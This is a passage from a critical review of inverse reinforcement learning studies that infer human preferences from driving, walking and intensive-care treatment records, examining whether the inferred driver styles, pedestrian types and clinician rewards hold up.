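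The cost has three features: squared deviation from a desired speed, squared acceleration and squared jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. The team calculated the desired speed from the curvature of the road. They then compared three models:

- A single cost function for all trajectories.
- A clustered model, which groups trajectories by their features and fits one cost function to each group.
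- A nearest-neighbour model, which fits a cost function to every training trajectory. To predict a new driver, it finds the trajectories with the most similar features and blends their cost functions.

The table gives the average distance in metres between predicted and actual positions, on simulated data and on the roundabouts.

| Model | Simulated data | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Single cost function | 0.056 | 9.91 |
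| Clusters | 0.0098 (2 clusters) | 8.67 (3 clusters) |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0032 (1 neighbour) | 6.46 (19 neighbours) |

On the roundabouts, three clusters reduce the error by 13% and nearest neighbours reduce it by 35%. The larger reduction shows that trajectories vary within the three clusters, but it doesn't rule out distinct clusters in favour of a continuum. Sun and colleagues also simulated data from two well-separated groups of cost functions, with some variation inside each group, and even there the nearest-neighbour model had a third of the clustered model's error.

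Using more neighbours made predictions worse on simulated data but better on real data, which the team attributes to noisy and sparse measurements. They report the result for 19 neighbours because it was the best. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, so they probably chose 19 using the test trajectories, which would make 6.46 somewhat optimistic.

Ten students with a technical background in autonomous driving took part in two user studies. In the first, each student watched 60 videos of driving generated from the clustered model's cost functions, along with speed profiles. They chose one of three answers for the driver's preference: tracking a desired speed, minimizing acceleration, or no preference. Their answers largely matched the fitted costs.

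The match is evidence that the cost functions are interpretable, since people could recognize a preference from the driving it produced. But the students watched the model's driving, not that of the original drivers. They also chose from a list that already contained the expected answers, so they could not have reported that a driver seemed impatient, or that they saw five styles.

In the second study, the same ten students judged which of two generated videos better resembled a real one. They tended to choose videos from the clustered or nearest-neighbour model over those from the single cost function. This agrees with the prediction errors, but it is again evidence about how well the models imitate drivers, not about how many driving styles there are.

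### Differences between drivers and within one driver

A cost function for each trajectory does not separate lasting differences between people from temporary ones. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) fits a separate reward to each of 100 cars on the US-101 highway and compares these personal rewards with one general reward. The rewards depend on speed, comfort, the risk of being too close to the cars in front and behind, and how much the driver makes others brake.

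The model generates about 30 possible five-second paths for each traffic situation by combining lane choices with target speeds, and the reward determines each path's probability. The error is the distance between the car's actual final position and the closest of the three most probable paths. It averaged 4.50 m with standard rules for car-following and lane changes, 2.68 m with the general reward, and 2.07 m with personal rewards. The general reward thus accounts for most of the improvement over the standard rules, and personal rewards add a smaller, statistically significant amount.

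Part of this smaller amount may come from how the team divided the data. Each car appears for only 50 to 70 seconds. The team cut this recording into 50 five-second windows and used 35 for training and 15 for testing. The windows must overlap heavily. On a 60-second track they start about 1.1 seconds apart, so each shares nearly four of its five seconds with the next. Most test windows therefore contain driving that was also used to train the personal reward. The general reward was trained on only 20 cars, so it used no data from at least 80 of the 100 test cars.

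The advantage of personal rewards also depends on how the surrounding traffic is modelled. In the main test, the other cars follow their recorded paths unless the modelled driver gets in their way. When Huang and colleagues forecast the other cars' movements instead, as a self-driving car would have to, the personal error rose to 2.32 m and the general error to only 2.72 m. When they also used forecasts to learn the rewards, the errors were 2.35 m and 3.16 m. Personal rewards gave the lower error each time, by 0.4 to 0.8 m.

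A reward inferred reliably from one minute of driving may not describe the person. Someone late for work could have a different reward the next day, and a driver stuck behind a lorry may seem to value a steady speed. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Based Stochastic Driver Behavior Learning*, Ozkan, Rocque and Ma (2021) had one person drive nine car-following scenarios in a simulator, 30 times each, to look for such variation. The driver's speed and acceleration varied considerably between repetitions of the same scenario.

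The team fitted a separate cost function to each three-second segment, then fitted a probability distribution to the resulting weights. Using this distribution instead of a single cost function for this driver reduced the speed error from 1.88 to 1.43 m/s and the acceleration error from 0.77 to 0.56 m/s². So one person's driving, like the roundabout data, can be too varied for one cost function to describe.

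This doesn't establish that the driver's preferences changed every three seconds, because a cost function fitted to such a short segment will also fit slips and delayed reactions. Ozkan and colleagues also used different features for steady following, unsteady following and free driving, which may account for some of the improvement. In *Uncovering Interpretable Internal States of Merging Tasks at Highway On-Ramps*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) fitted three hidden states to 789 merges and found that behaviour can change in stages even within one manoeuvre. Their states describe the interaction between cars, though, rather than rewards.

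A fair test of driving classes would compare the variation between people with the variation within each person. If one driver's rewards on different days differ as much as two drivers' rewards do, a class describes a trip or a mood rather than the driver. The US-101 data cannot support this test because they contain only one pass by each car along the road section.

### Groups in a continuum

Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style*, used repeated observations of the same drivers. A research project had provided instrumented cars to drivers in Ann Arbor, Michigan, who drove wherever and whenever they liked. The team fitted a separate reward to each of 42 drivers, who had between 11 and 60 car-following events each, and then looked for groups. This order is better for testing whether drivers form distinct groups,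 because it doesn't assume that they do.

They divided speed and following distance into five intervals each, and gave every one of the 25 combinations its own reward weight. K-means then sorted the 42 lists of weights into four groups:

- Drivers in group 1 prefer high speed and a short distance, which the paper calls a confident style.
- Drivers in group 2 prefer about 100 to 120 km/h and a longer distance.
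- Drivers in group 3 prefer the same speeds as group 2 but a shorter distance.
- Drivers in group 4 prefer lower speed and a short distance.

Sheng and colleagues chose four groups by the elbow method. They plotted how far drivers were from their group's average for different numbers of groups, and picked the point where the curve began to flatten. Such a curve can drop steeply and then flatten even when there are no natural groups. For example, if drivers are spread evenly along one scale of preferred distance, dividing them into K equal groups reduces the squared distance from the group averages to $1/K^2$ of its original value, which is 25% for two groups, 11% for three, 6% for four and 4% for five.

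The team found that the groups also differ in their recorded speeds and distances. This difference helps describe the groups, but it isn't independent evidence for them, because the reward features are those same speeds and distances. The team then tried to assign seven other drivers to groups, using at most ten events per driver. At best, the method placed six of the seven correctly (85.7%). With fewer than six events per driver, it placed at most four correctly.

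*A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2026) makes the same difficulty explicit. Its method groups trajectories by similarity before fitting any rewards, so K need not be specified. It links each trajectory to its nearest neighbours and treats disconnected parts of the resulting network as clusters. If behaviour forms a continuum and the network stays connected, a second algorithm still divides it into communities, using settings chosen to make the divisions stable. Stable groups can therefore come from data without gaps.

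*SocialTraj* (2025) describes each surrounding vehicle by a continuous angle instead of assigning it to a class. The angle represents social value orientation, which is how a driver weighs their own interests against other people's. The model updates its estimate of the angle as it observes more of the vehicle's path. Such a model could provide better evidence for classes than a mixture can. If the angles of many drivers clustered around three values, the clusters would come from the data, because the model doesn't assume them.

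The evidence so far favours a continuum of driving styles, or at least gives little reason to believe in sharp boundaries. Variation within clusters improves predictions, individual rewards improve somewhat on a general one, and the studies that report classes have not shown gaps between them. Classes may still be a practical summary when there are only a few minutes of data per driver, which is why Sheng and colleagues used them.

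### Does "aggressive" survive a change of setting?

In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) fit separate rewards to aggressive, normal and cautious drivers in Automatum, a dataset of recorded traffic. They sort drivers into these groups before fitting the rewards, using two measures. Time headway is the distance to the car in front divided by one's own speed, and inverse time-to-collision is the closing speed divided by that distance. They use thresholds on these measures to classify each moment as low, medium or high risk, and label drivers aggressive if they spend a large share of the time at high risk.

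This is a sensible way to produce varied traffic for testing self-driving cars, which is the paper's purpose. But the fitted rewards cannot confirm that drivers come in three types, because the team used thresholds to define the types, including "aggressive", before fitting the rewards.

The label a driver gets depends heavily on the model's features. Someone who follows other cars closely at a high but steady speed could count as aggressive by the measures in *HAD-Gen*. The same driver would appear to like smooth driving in the roundabout model of Sun and colleagues, which has no feature for other cars. In the simulator of Likmeta and colleagues, nobody can tailgate because the controller keeps a safe distance. Researchers would have to refit the same drivers with different features to find out whether the same groups would appear. The results for the ten drivers in SUMO give some reason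 to doubt it, since their groups changed even when the features didn't.

Traffic density can also change a driver's label without any change in what the driver wants. A driver who travels at 30 m/s with a gap of 60 m has a headway of 2 seconds. In heavy traffic the same driver might travel at 15 m/s with a gap of 15 m, because other cars would move into a larger gap. The headway is now 1 second, so a threshold between 1 and 2 seconds would give the driver a different label.

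Sheng and colleagues remark that driving slowly and following at a short distance, as their fourth group does, is the usual strategy in fairly heavy traffic. That group may therefore consist of people who drive at busy times. The Michigan data could help check this, because they contain more than ten car-following events for each of 49 drivers. One could fit each driver's light-traffic and heavy-traffic events separately and see whether the driver stays in the same group.

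Each of these studies derives its styles from a single source of data. *HAD-Gen* reports that its simulated drivers reached their goal in 91% of generalization tests and collided in 7%, but this measures how well the resulting policies drive, not whether another set of recordings would yield the same three rewards. Sun's team could have run a small replication by fitting the German and American roundabouts separately and comparing the clusters.

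A driving style that replicates could still be wrongly explained, because drivers may differ in something other than reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) lets planning depth (how far ahead a person looks) vary with the situation. One dataset comes from 47 people who played a highway overtaking game in which driving faster earned more points. The possible planning depths range from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds.

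Suppose two such players are driving at 30 m/s and approach a car 40 m ahead that is moving at 20 m/s. At constant speed they would hit it after 4 seconds. The player who looks 4.8 seconds ahead foresees the collision and brakes or changes lane, while the one who looks 2.4 seconds ahead sees no danger yet and keeps going. Both may dislike collisions equally, but a model that gives them the same planning depth could explain the difference only by their rewards, and an analyst might call the second player aggressive.

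## People walking: instructed walkers and street pedestrians

In the highway studies, nobody knew independently what each driver wanted. Experimenters can come closer to knowing what people want by telling them what to care about. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin told people walking through a virtual room to follow a path and, in some trials, also to avoid obstacles or collect targets. They then inferred rewards from the walks alone, so the inferred rewards can be checked against the instructions.

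### A reward made of several parts

Their model has no reward classes. It divides one reward into modules, each of which covers a sub-task such as avoiding obstacles, and all modules influence every step. In the version by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, the value of a step $a$ is a sum over modules $n$ and over the objects $m$ that belong to each module:

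$$Q(s,a)=\sum_n\sum_m r_n\,\gamma_n^{\,d_{nm}(s,a)}$$

Here $r_n$ is the module's reward (negative for obstacles), $\gamma_n$ is its own discount factor, and $d_{nm}$ is the distance to the object after the step. A Boltzmann policy converts these values into probabilities.

Modular models and mixtures of classes predict different behaviour when two goals conflict. Suppose a walker can go left, straight on or right. A target module gives these options values of 2, 1.5 and 0, and a path module gives them 0, 1.5 and 2. The modular model adds the values to get 2, 3 and 2, so the walker has a 58% chance of compromising by going straight on. A mixture in which half the people care only about targets and half only about the path predicts that the crowd will split up, with 33% going left, 35% straight on and 33% right.

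The two models can also describe the same walk differently. *Social wayfinding in virtual reality* describes walkers who have one overall goal, to reach the right gate on time, and whose subgoals change constantly as they avoid obstacles. A switching model might assign such a walker to an "approach" class, then to an "avoid" class, and then back to "approach". In a modular model the rewards can stay constant, because an obstacle matters more as the walker gets closer to it.

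Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, introduced this kind of IRL, partly to reduce computation. Their three modules have 121 states each, or 363 in total, whereas a model that tracks all combinations of these states would have more than 1.7 million. They first compute the value of each state in a module with that module's reward set to 1, and then estimate only three weights, which must add up to 1.

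They tested the method on a simulated avatar rather than on people, so they knew the true weights. The typical error in the recovered weights was below 0.15 for almost all combinations they tried. The same reward can produce very different paths. An avatar whose reward depended only on obstacles wandered off in many directions, but the method still recovered its weights well. The estimates became unreliable when the walkway had fewer than about 20 objects, because the avatar met too few of them.

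### Twenty-five people in a virtual room

Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to 25 undergraduates who wore a head-mounted display and physically walked through a room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres. A grey line on the floor led to a green disk, where the trial ended. The room also contained 12 blue spheres (targets) and 12 red cubes (obstacles), which disappeared when the walker touched them. Each person completed four trials under each of four instructions, always in this order:

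1. Follow the path.
2. Follow the path and avoid the obstacles.
3. Follow the path and collect the targets.
4. Do all three.

Walkers were not paid for good performance, but they heard a sound when they touched a target or an obstacle. If the instruction had mentioned that kind of object, the sound was a fanfare for a target and a buzzer for an obstacle. Otherwise, it was a soft pop. The recovered rewards may therefore reflect the sounds as well as the instructions.

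The team fitted three rewards and three discount factors separately for each person and instruction. Each fit used three of the four trials, about 300 steps in total, and the team tested the result on the fourth, which had a different path and arrangement of objects. The model divided the room into 0.57 m squares, about the length of a step in virtual reality, and allowed 16 walking directions.

On average, the recovered rewards matched the instructions. The obstacle module had more weight when people had to avoid obstacles, and the target module had more when they had to collect targets. The path had a high weight throughout, perhaps because people saw staying near it as their main task. Obstacles had some weight even when the instruction didn't mention them, and people did leave the path to avoid them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is a habit from walking around real obstacles.

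The researchers chose the three modules, so the model could not have revealed a fourth concern, such as getting the trial over with. But nothing in the fit forced the weights to change in the right direction, so the fact that they did is better evidence than a plausible name for a class. The weights are relative, however, so one can change because another does. If a person's raw weights for targets, obstacles and the path are 1, 1 and 2, obstacles have a 25% share. If the person then stops caring about targets, that share rises to 33% without any change in how much the person dislikes obstacles.

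The team also tested whether the fitted values were stable across conditions. For each person, they took the obstacle reward from the second condition, the target reward from the third, and the average of the path rewards from those two conditions. They rescaled these and compared them with the rewards fitted to the fourth condition, and did the same for the discount factors. The table shows averages over the 25 people, with obstacle rewards as absolute values.

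| | Target | Obstacle | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, combined from conditions 2 and 3 | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Reward, fitted to condition 4 | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |
| Discount factor, combined from conditions 2 and 3 | 0.773 | 0.689 | 0.928 |
| Discount factor, fitted to condition 4 | 0.768 | 0.679 | 0.936 |

The group averages agree very closely, and they come from separate trials with different instructions. But they would also match if some people's rewards had risen and others' had fallen by the same amount, so a correlation across the 25 people would be a stronger test. The rewards for objects not mentioned in the instruction were not stable.

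The discount factors describe how quickly the value of the path, targets and obstacles falls with distance. Five steps away, at 0.57 m per step, a point on the path keeps 72% of its value, a target 27% and an obstacle only 14%. People thus plan ahead for the path but respond to obstacles late. However, a higher reward can partly make up for a lower discount factor. At a distance of two steps, a reward of 0.2 with a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect as a reward of 0.4 with a discount factor of 0.636, so behaviour at several distances is needed to separate the two.

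### How much the fitted rewards add

The team tested the model's predictions by placing it where the person had been and comparing the direction it chose with the direction the person took. The table gives the average difference in degrees for four of the models they compared.

| Model | Path | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRL without modules | 53.9 | 53.4 | 59.9 | 51.1 |
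| Fitted rewards, discount factor fixed at 0.99 | 18.2 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 31.6 |
| Rewards set by the instruction, fitted discount factors | 17.7 | 27.7 | 30.0 | 29.8 |
| Fitted rewards and discount factors | 17.9 | 27.4 | 27.0 | 27.7 |

The third model, the most informative comparison, assigns fixed rewards of +1 or −1 to the sub-tasks in the instruction and 0 to the rest. In the first two conditions it predicts as well as the full model. Fitting the rewards reduces the error by about 3 degrees when people collect targets and by about 2 degrees when they do all three tasks. Most of the predictive success therefore comes from knowing which sub-tasks matter and how their influence fades with distance, and a smaller part comes from the exact reward values.

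An analysis of variance confirmed that the weights also differed between people who had received the same instruction. Zhang and colleagues did not examine whether these people fall into groups, but their public data would allow an unusually good test of mixture models, because the instruction and the walker are known for every trial. A researcher could hide the instructions, fit a mixture to all 400 trials and check whether the classes match the four conditions or instead group the trials by walker.

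### Pedestrians in streets and crowds

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly used IRL to predict where pedestrians will go, often so that a robot can avoid them. Chandra, Karnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Real World Unstructured Pedestrian Crowds*, recorded a busy campus crossing with a laser scanner. For each pedestrian in a scene, they fitted separate weights for distance to the goal, distance to other people and effort, reasoning that some people may be more risk-averse and others in more of a hurry.

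The data for this crossing come from only 20 real trajectories after processing, five in each of four directions. The team built scenes of three pedestrians by combining one trajectory from each of three directions. This gives $5^3=125$ scenes for each of the four possible choices of directions, or 500 in total. Unless all 20 pedestrians crossed at the same time, many scenes combine people who never met and so could not have reacted to each other. The team trained on 60% of the data and tested on 40%. If they split the data by scene, nearly every pedestrian in the test set was also in the training set.

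The average distance between predicted and actual positions was 0.26 m, against 0.40 m for a single-agent model. The abstract describes the improvement on this dataset as more than twofold, which these figures don't support. On five older pedestrian datasets, the averages were 0.22 m and 0.52 m. The paper evaluates the rewards by their predictions and does not compare the weights of different pedestrians, so it provides no evidence about whether there are cautious and hurried types.

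In related work, *Safety or efficiency?* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used IRL to estimate the crossing motivations of intoxicated pedestrians. Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025) examined real encounters between drivers and pedestrians and asked whether the importance of each feature depends on how much protection the surroundings offer. Researchers can observe both intoxication and protection, so neither has to be inferred as a hidden class. For cyclists, a master's thesis by Andretta reports that the reward weights of cautious and aggressive riding styles form separate clusters, but it fits a reward to each style rather than recovering the styles from unlabelled rides.

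The word "mixture" can also mislead, because a mixture's components don't always represent different preferences. In *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues use a mixture distribution to describe how people walk around each other. Its components represent decisions such as passing on the left or on the right, which can differ between two people with identical preferences.

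### Reward mixtures tested only in simulation

No published study appears to have fitted a mixture or switching reward model to recorded street pedestrians. The nearest attempt is *CAMP-IRL Agents*, in which Alvarez and Noda adapted Choi and Kim's Dirichlet process mixture to a street map of part of Tokyo. They had no suitable real data, so they created 150 artificial trajectories with small detours. The simulated pedestrians were in five groups, one group each for those looking for restaurants, books, cinemas, clothes and supermarkets.

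The model returned seven profiles. Three each matched one of the original groups, and four were combinations. Alvarez and Noda then simulated pedestrians with these seven profiles and fitted the model again. This second fit returned eight profiles, of which three were identical to earlier ones and two were moderately similar. It used new trajectories, so it was not a pure test of stability. But both fits gave the wrong number of classes, even though the data contained five groups by design.

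Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the usual weighted sum of features with a neural network. One part is common to all classes and another is specific to each class, and the method can add or remove classes during fitting. They evaluated it on three simulated benchmarks. *Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Intention, Unlabeled, and Overlapping Demonstrations* addresses the failure of existing methods for unlabelled data to learn the rewards when demonstrations overlap. This problem would also arise with street pedestrians, because people with different purposes often walk along the same stretch of street.

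Practical obstacles may explain why nobody has gone further. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* points out the restriction to discrete states, which is a particular problem here because a pedestrian's situation includes the continuous positions and speeds of everyone nearby. In *Inferring pedestrian decision-making through inverse reinforcement learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2024) plan to sort pedestrians into types, but their current model assumes that all pedestrians are alike. They have data on walks by 30 people along a shopping street in Nanjing, but have so far tried their method only on a standard control problem, balancing a pole on a cart.

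### Hidden destinations

Even with enough recordings, a street camera doesn't show where people are going. Suppose a street has trees along its left side that nobody cares about. Half the pedestrians are heading for a station on the left, just outside the camera's view, and half for a bus stop on the right. At each of five points, people going to the station step left with probability 80%, and the others with probability 20%.

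An analyst fits a mixture with K = 2 that includes trees as a feature but not destinations. One class will prefer the tree side by $\log(0.8/0.2)=1.39$ units, and the other will prefer the opposite side equally strongly. A pedestrian who steps to the left four times out of five belongs to the first class with a responsibility of 0.98. As with the Porto trips, neither stability nor replication would expose the error. If the city moved the trees to the other side, the model would predict that the two groups swap sides, but in reality nobody would change their route.

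The five groups in the artificial Tokyo data are in effect kinds of destination. *TRAIL-IRL* (Zhu, Fang and Zheng, 2026) likewise illustrates different rewards with two people in a shopping centre, one who prefers an electronics shop and one who prefers a clothing shop. A destination can reasonably be called a reward, since people want to get there, but it is a mistake to interpret such a class as a lasting taste or a type of person, because the same person may go to the other shop tomorrow.

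Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem because all their walkers had to reach the same green disk. For pedestrians outside the laboratory, many models treat the probable destinations as known, according to the survey *Pedestrian Models for Autonomous Driving Part II* (2020). *Survey on Vision-based Path Prediction* (2018) reports that the first IRL method in that field requires the goal as an input, and that a later method estimates it from the last few video frames.

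Researchers often use the end of a recording as the destination, but this can hide real preferences. To test whether greenery attracts pedestrians, Yang and colleagues cut each walk into five-second pieces and treat the last position in each piece as its destination. If someone makes a detour to look at a tree, the piece may end beside the tree, and the detour can then count as the shortest route to the "destination" in the model. In this experiment, the team knew the real destination because they had asked everyone to walk to the next road crossing.

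It is difficult to estimate a pedestrian's destination from the early part of their path. *Transferable Pedestrian Motion Prediction Models at Intersections* (2018) gives an example in which a pedestrian heading for one of two possible goals starts on a path that fits the other. More information about the person can help. *First-Person Activity Forecasting with Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) predicts people's goals in two homes, two offices and a laboratory. In one home, the goal prediction score was 0.67 with position alone and 0.85 with the full set of features describing the person's state and actions. The full set was also better in the other home and both offices, but not in the laboratory.

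People can also change their destination on the way. *Modeling and Inferring Human Intents and Latent Functional Objects for Trajectory Prediction* (2016) treats destinations in video as hidden and allows for such changes when it analyses a complete recording. It does not use IRL, but an analyst could use a similar method to estimate where each person was going at each moment, and then use a reward model to check whether people with the same destination still differ.

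The remaining differences may also come from how randomly people walk rather than from their rewards. Zhu, Fang and Zheng add a third shopper, who wants to reach the same electronics shop as the first but makes more detours. Most mixture models use the same choice consistency $\beta$ for everyone, so this irregularity can look like a different preference. With a preference of 2 units for the direct route, a walker takes it 88% of the time if $\beta=1$ and 73% of the time if $\beta=0.5$. To fit the 73% rate, a model that fixes $\beta$ at 1 would need a second reward class with a preference of 1 unit. *TRAIL-IRL* therefore combines each reward class with several levels of randomness, although its real data come from migrating storks.

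Differences in behaviour may also come from perception. In a doctoral thesis, Wang (2026) explains pedestrians' crossing decisions as nearly optimal given their imprecise vision. A pedestrian who misjudges an approaching car's speed may step into a gap that is too small, and a researcher using a reward model that assumes perfect vision would conclude that this person cares little about safety.

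## Treatment decisions in intensive care

Intensive-care records contain a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, often hour by hour. Researchers have used them to infer what clinicians are trying to achieve. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019), for example, is a study of what clinicians optimize when they give vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

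Most of this work relies on MIMIC, a public database from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, a review, covers six papers on treatment decisions in intensive care. Five used a version of MIMIC, and two inferred rewards. Studies that agree may therefore have analysed some of the same patients, so their agreement is weak evidence of replication.

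### From a hospital record to states and actions

Hospital staff take some measurements more often than others. They may record heart rate several times an hour, but blood acidity only once in several hours. To turn such a record into an MDP, the analyst must choose a time step, a set of dose levels, a way to fill in missing values and a rule for which patients to include.

Most analysts divide each stay into windows of equal length. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, list 13 papers on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Ten used only four-hour windows, a convention from an influential 2018 paper.

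Averaging measurements over a wide time window can hide the reason for a treatment. Suppose a patient's mean blood pressure is 55 mmHg at 1:00, the clinician gives fluid at 1:30, and the pressure is 75 at 2:30 and 3:30. The average over the four-hour window is 68, so the clinician appears to have given fluid to a patient with acceptable blood pressure. A reward fitted to many such records would understate how much clinicians want to avoid low pressure. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) prevent this in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* by ending the window at the moment of treatment and moving later measurements to the next window.

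The window also affects the recorded dose. Sun and Tang use fluid levels from 0 to 4, with thresholds proportional to the length of the window. If a patient receives 500 mL in one hour and nothing for the next three, the one-hour data show level 4 followed by three zeros, while the four-hour data show a single level 2.

The choice of time step can even change how far ahead the clinician is assumed to look. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 80 hours away keeps 82% of its value if steps last four hours, but only 45% if they last one hour.

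Missing values require further assumptions. *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care* (Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues, 2024) carries the last measurement forward until there is a new one, and uses a "normal" value before the first. A patient who has not yet had a lactate test is therefore recorded as having normal lactate. If a worried clinician starts treatment before ordering the test, the model's data show a clinician treating a patient with normal lactate.

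Rules about which patients to include can remove whole kinds of decision from the data. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019) began with 8,860 admissions in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*. They left out patients who spent less than 24 hours on a ventilator or did not leave the hospital successfully, and analysed the 707 admissions in which clinicians used the sedative propofol. These rules exclude patients who died, whose clinicians may at some point have aimed for comfort instead of recovery.

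### One reward for ventilation and sedation

Yu and colleagues fitted one reward function to all clinicians. They used ten-minute time steps and eight actions, each combining a ventilator setting (on or off) with one of four propofol levels. They designed the reward's seven components with guidance from clinicians, so they only had to infer how important each one is.

The fitting method, Bayesian IRL, repeatedly changes the weights slightly, computes the best policy for the new weights, and tends to keep changes that make the clinicians' recorded actions more probable. The team compared the result with a baseline that weights all seven components equally.

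| Component | Baseline weight | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Vital signs within the normal range | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Sharp changes in vital signs (penalty) | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Patient remains off the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Off the ventilator with poor oxygenation (penalty) | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Patient remains on the ventilator | 0.14 | 0.28 |
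| Putting the patient back on the ventilator (penalty) | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting additional time on the ventilator. The second conclusion is uncertain because the text calls the sixth component a cost, but the printed formula adds it to the reward, which would make it a bonus for staying on the ventilator. If the team's program used the same sign, the weight of 0.28 means that doctors favour more time on the ventilator, contrary to the paper's conclusion.

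On 141 test admissions, the policy from the inferred weights matched the clinicians' ventilation decisions 99.7% of the time, and the baseline policy 99.6%. For sedation, the figures were 54.2% and 53.9%. The two sets of weights are very different, but agreement with the clinicians' actions gives almost no reason to prefer either.

High agreement on ventilation is easy to achieve because a patient's ventilation status rarely changes within ten minutes. A patient who spends 48 hours on a ventilator and the next 24 hours off it contributes 432 steps, with only one change. A rule that always keeps the current status would match 99.8% of these steps but never take a patient off a ventilator.

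Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, make a similar criticism and recommend measuring precision and recall. For the decision to remove a ventilator, precision is the share of the model's removals that clinicians also made, and recall is the share of the clinicians' removals that the model predicted. They also suggest that such different weights could lead to similar policies because the components are correlated. A failed removal both disturbs the patient's vital signs and prolongs their time on the ventilator.

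Checking agreement with actions can at least reject a bad reward, since three policies with randomly chosen weights matched only 35–46% of ventilation decisions.

### Removing departures from the consensus

Some clinicians make poor decisions or disagree with their colleagues. Bovenzi and colleagues therefore fitted a reward, removed the trajectories that departed most from it, and fitted the reward again. They applied this method to 4,488 patients with hypotension (low blood pressure) and 6,224 with sepsis, all from MIMIC.

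For each disease, they grouped the patients' measurements into 200 states. The actions for hypotension were no treatment, vasopressors, a rapid dose of epinephrine, or both drugs. For sepsis they were no treatment, ventilation, glucocorticoids, antibiotics or vasoactive drugs. The method then works as follows:

1. Fit a maximum-entropy IRL model to all trajectories. This gives each state a reward between −1 and 1.
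2. For every decision, calculate the expected reward of the next state under the chosen treatment, $r_{sel}$, and under the treatment that the model considers best, $r_{opt}$.
3. Give each trajectory of $n$ decisions the score $C=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (r_{opt}(t)-r_{sel}(t))\right)$, and remove those with the lowest scores.
4. Fit a new reward to the remaining trajectories.

The score depends on the average shortfall, so one serious departure can have little effect on the score for a long stay. If one of 20 decisions has a shortfall of 1.0 and the rest have none, the average is 0.05. The method would rank that stay above one in which every decision fell short by 0.1.

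The main results come from keeping half of the trajectories. For hypotension, the states with the highest rewards hardly changed, but those with the lowest rewards now corresponded to sicker patients. In the 25 states with the lowest rewards, average lactate rose from 4.5 to 5.3 mmol/L, and AST, an enzyme that indicates liver damage, rose from 858 to 2,067 units per litre. For sepsis, rewards changed in both directions across many states.

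As a check, the team also removed half of the hypotension trajectories at random. Average AST in the lowest states rose only from 710 to 735, compared with a rise to 2,187 or 3,622, depending on the cut-off, when they removed trajectories by score. This is good evidence that the change comes from which trajectories are removed and not simply from having fewer of them.

The sepsis reward deserves less confidence. Bovenzi and colleagues started each sepsis fit from random weights, so the second reward could differ from the first even without any removals. The highest-reward sepsis states are also hard to interpret as goals, because clinicians presumably don't want their patients to need nearly pure oxygen. Patients in those states were breathing 97% oxygen on average before the removals and 100% afterwards, compared with about 21% in ordinary air.

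Bovenzi and colleagues argue that the two rewards cannot be equivalent because the recommended treatments changed. This is correct, but it doesn't show that the second reward is closer to what clinicians value. The removed trajectories were no more likely to end in death in hospital (p = 0.29 for hypotension and 0.51 for sepsis), so the mortality data don't support calling them worse care. They did tend to end in states with lower reward, but that reward came from the model itself, so it is not independent evidence.

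If 60% of clinicians prefer early vasopressors and 40% prefer to wait, the first fit will favour early treatment. Keeping the half of the trajectories closest to that fit could remove every clinician who waits and a sixth of the others. The second reward would then make the preference for early treatment look unanimous. A mixture model with K = 2 could keep both groups without deciding which is right.

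### Which patients appeared to lose out

The method removed a similar share of trajectories from each demographic group, except that it removed more from Hispanic or Latino patients with sepsis. Bovenzi and colleagues then compared how far each group's treatment fell short of the new consensus. They found differences between groups among hypotension patients but not among sepsis patients, although the paper's introduction attributes the differences to sepsis.

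Among hypotension patients, the shortfall was larger for Black patients than for White patients, and for single patients than for married, divorced or widowed ones. It was also larger for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes, than for those on Medicare, which mainly covers older people. Bovenzi and colleagues conclude that the groups with larger shortfalls would benefit more from standard treatment.

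These differences are small. The gap between Black and White patients is 0.0098 on a reward scale that runs from −1 to 1, and the largest gap, between single and widowed patients, is 0.0159. The paper reports 16 tests across diseases and demographic traits, so about one would fall below p = 0.05 by chance. Chance could easily explain the result for race (p = 0.036), but not the one for marital status (p < 0.000000001). The evidence on insurance is unclear because the text reports a significant difference but the summary table does not, and the reverse is true for language.

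Even a real difference in shortfall would not prove worse care. Widowed patients are usually older than single ones, and Medicare patients are usually older or disabled, as noted in the paper. Two patients in the same one of the 200 states can also need different treatment.

### "Intent" as a policy

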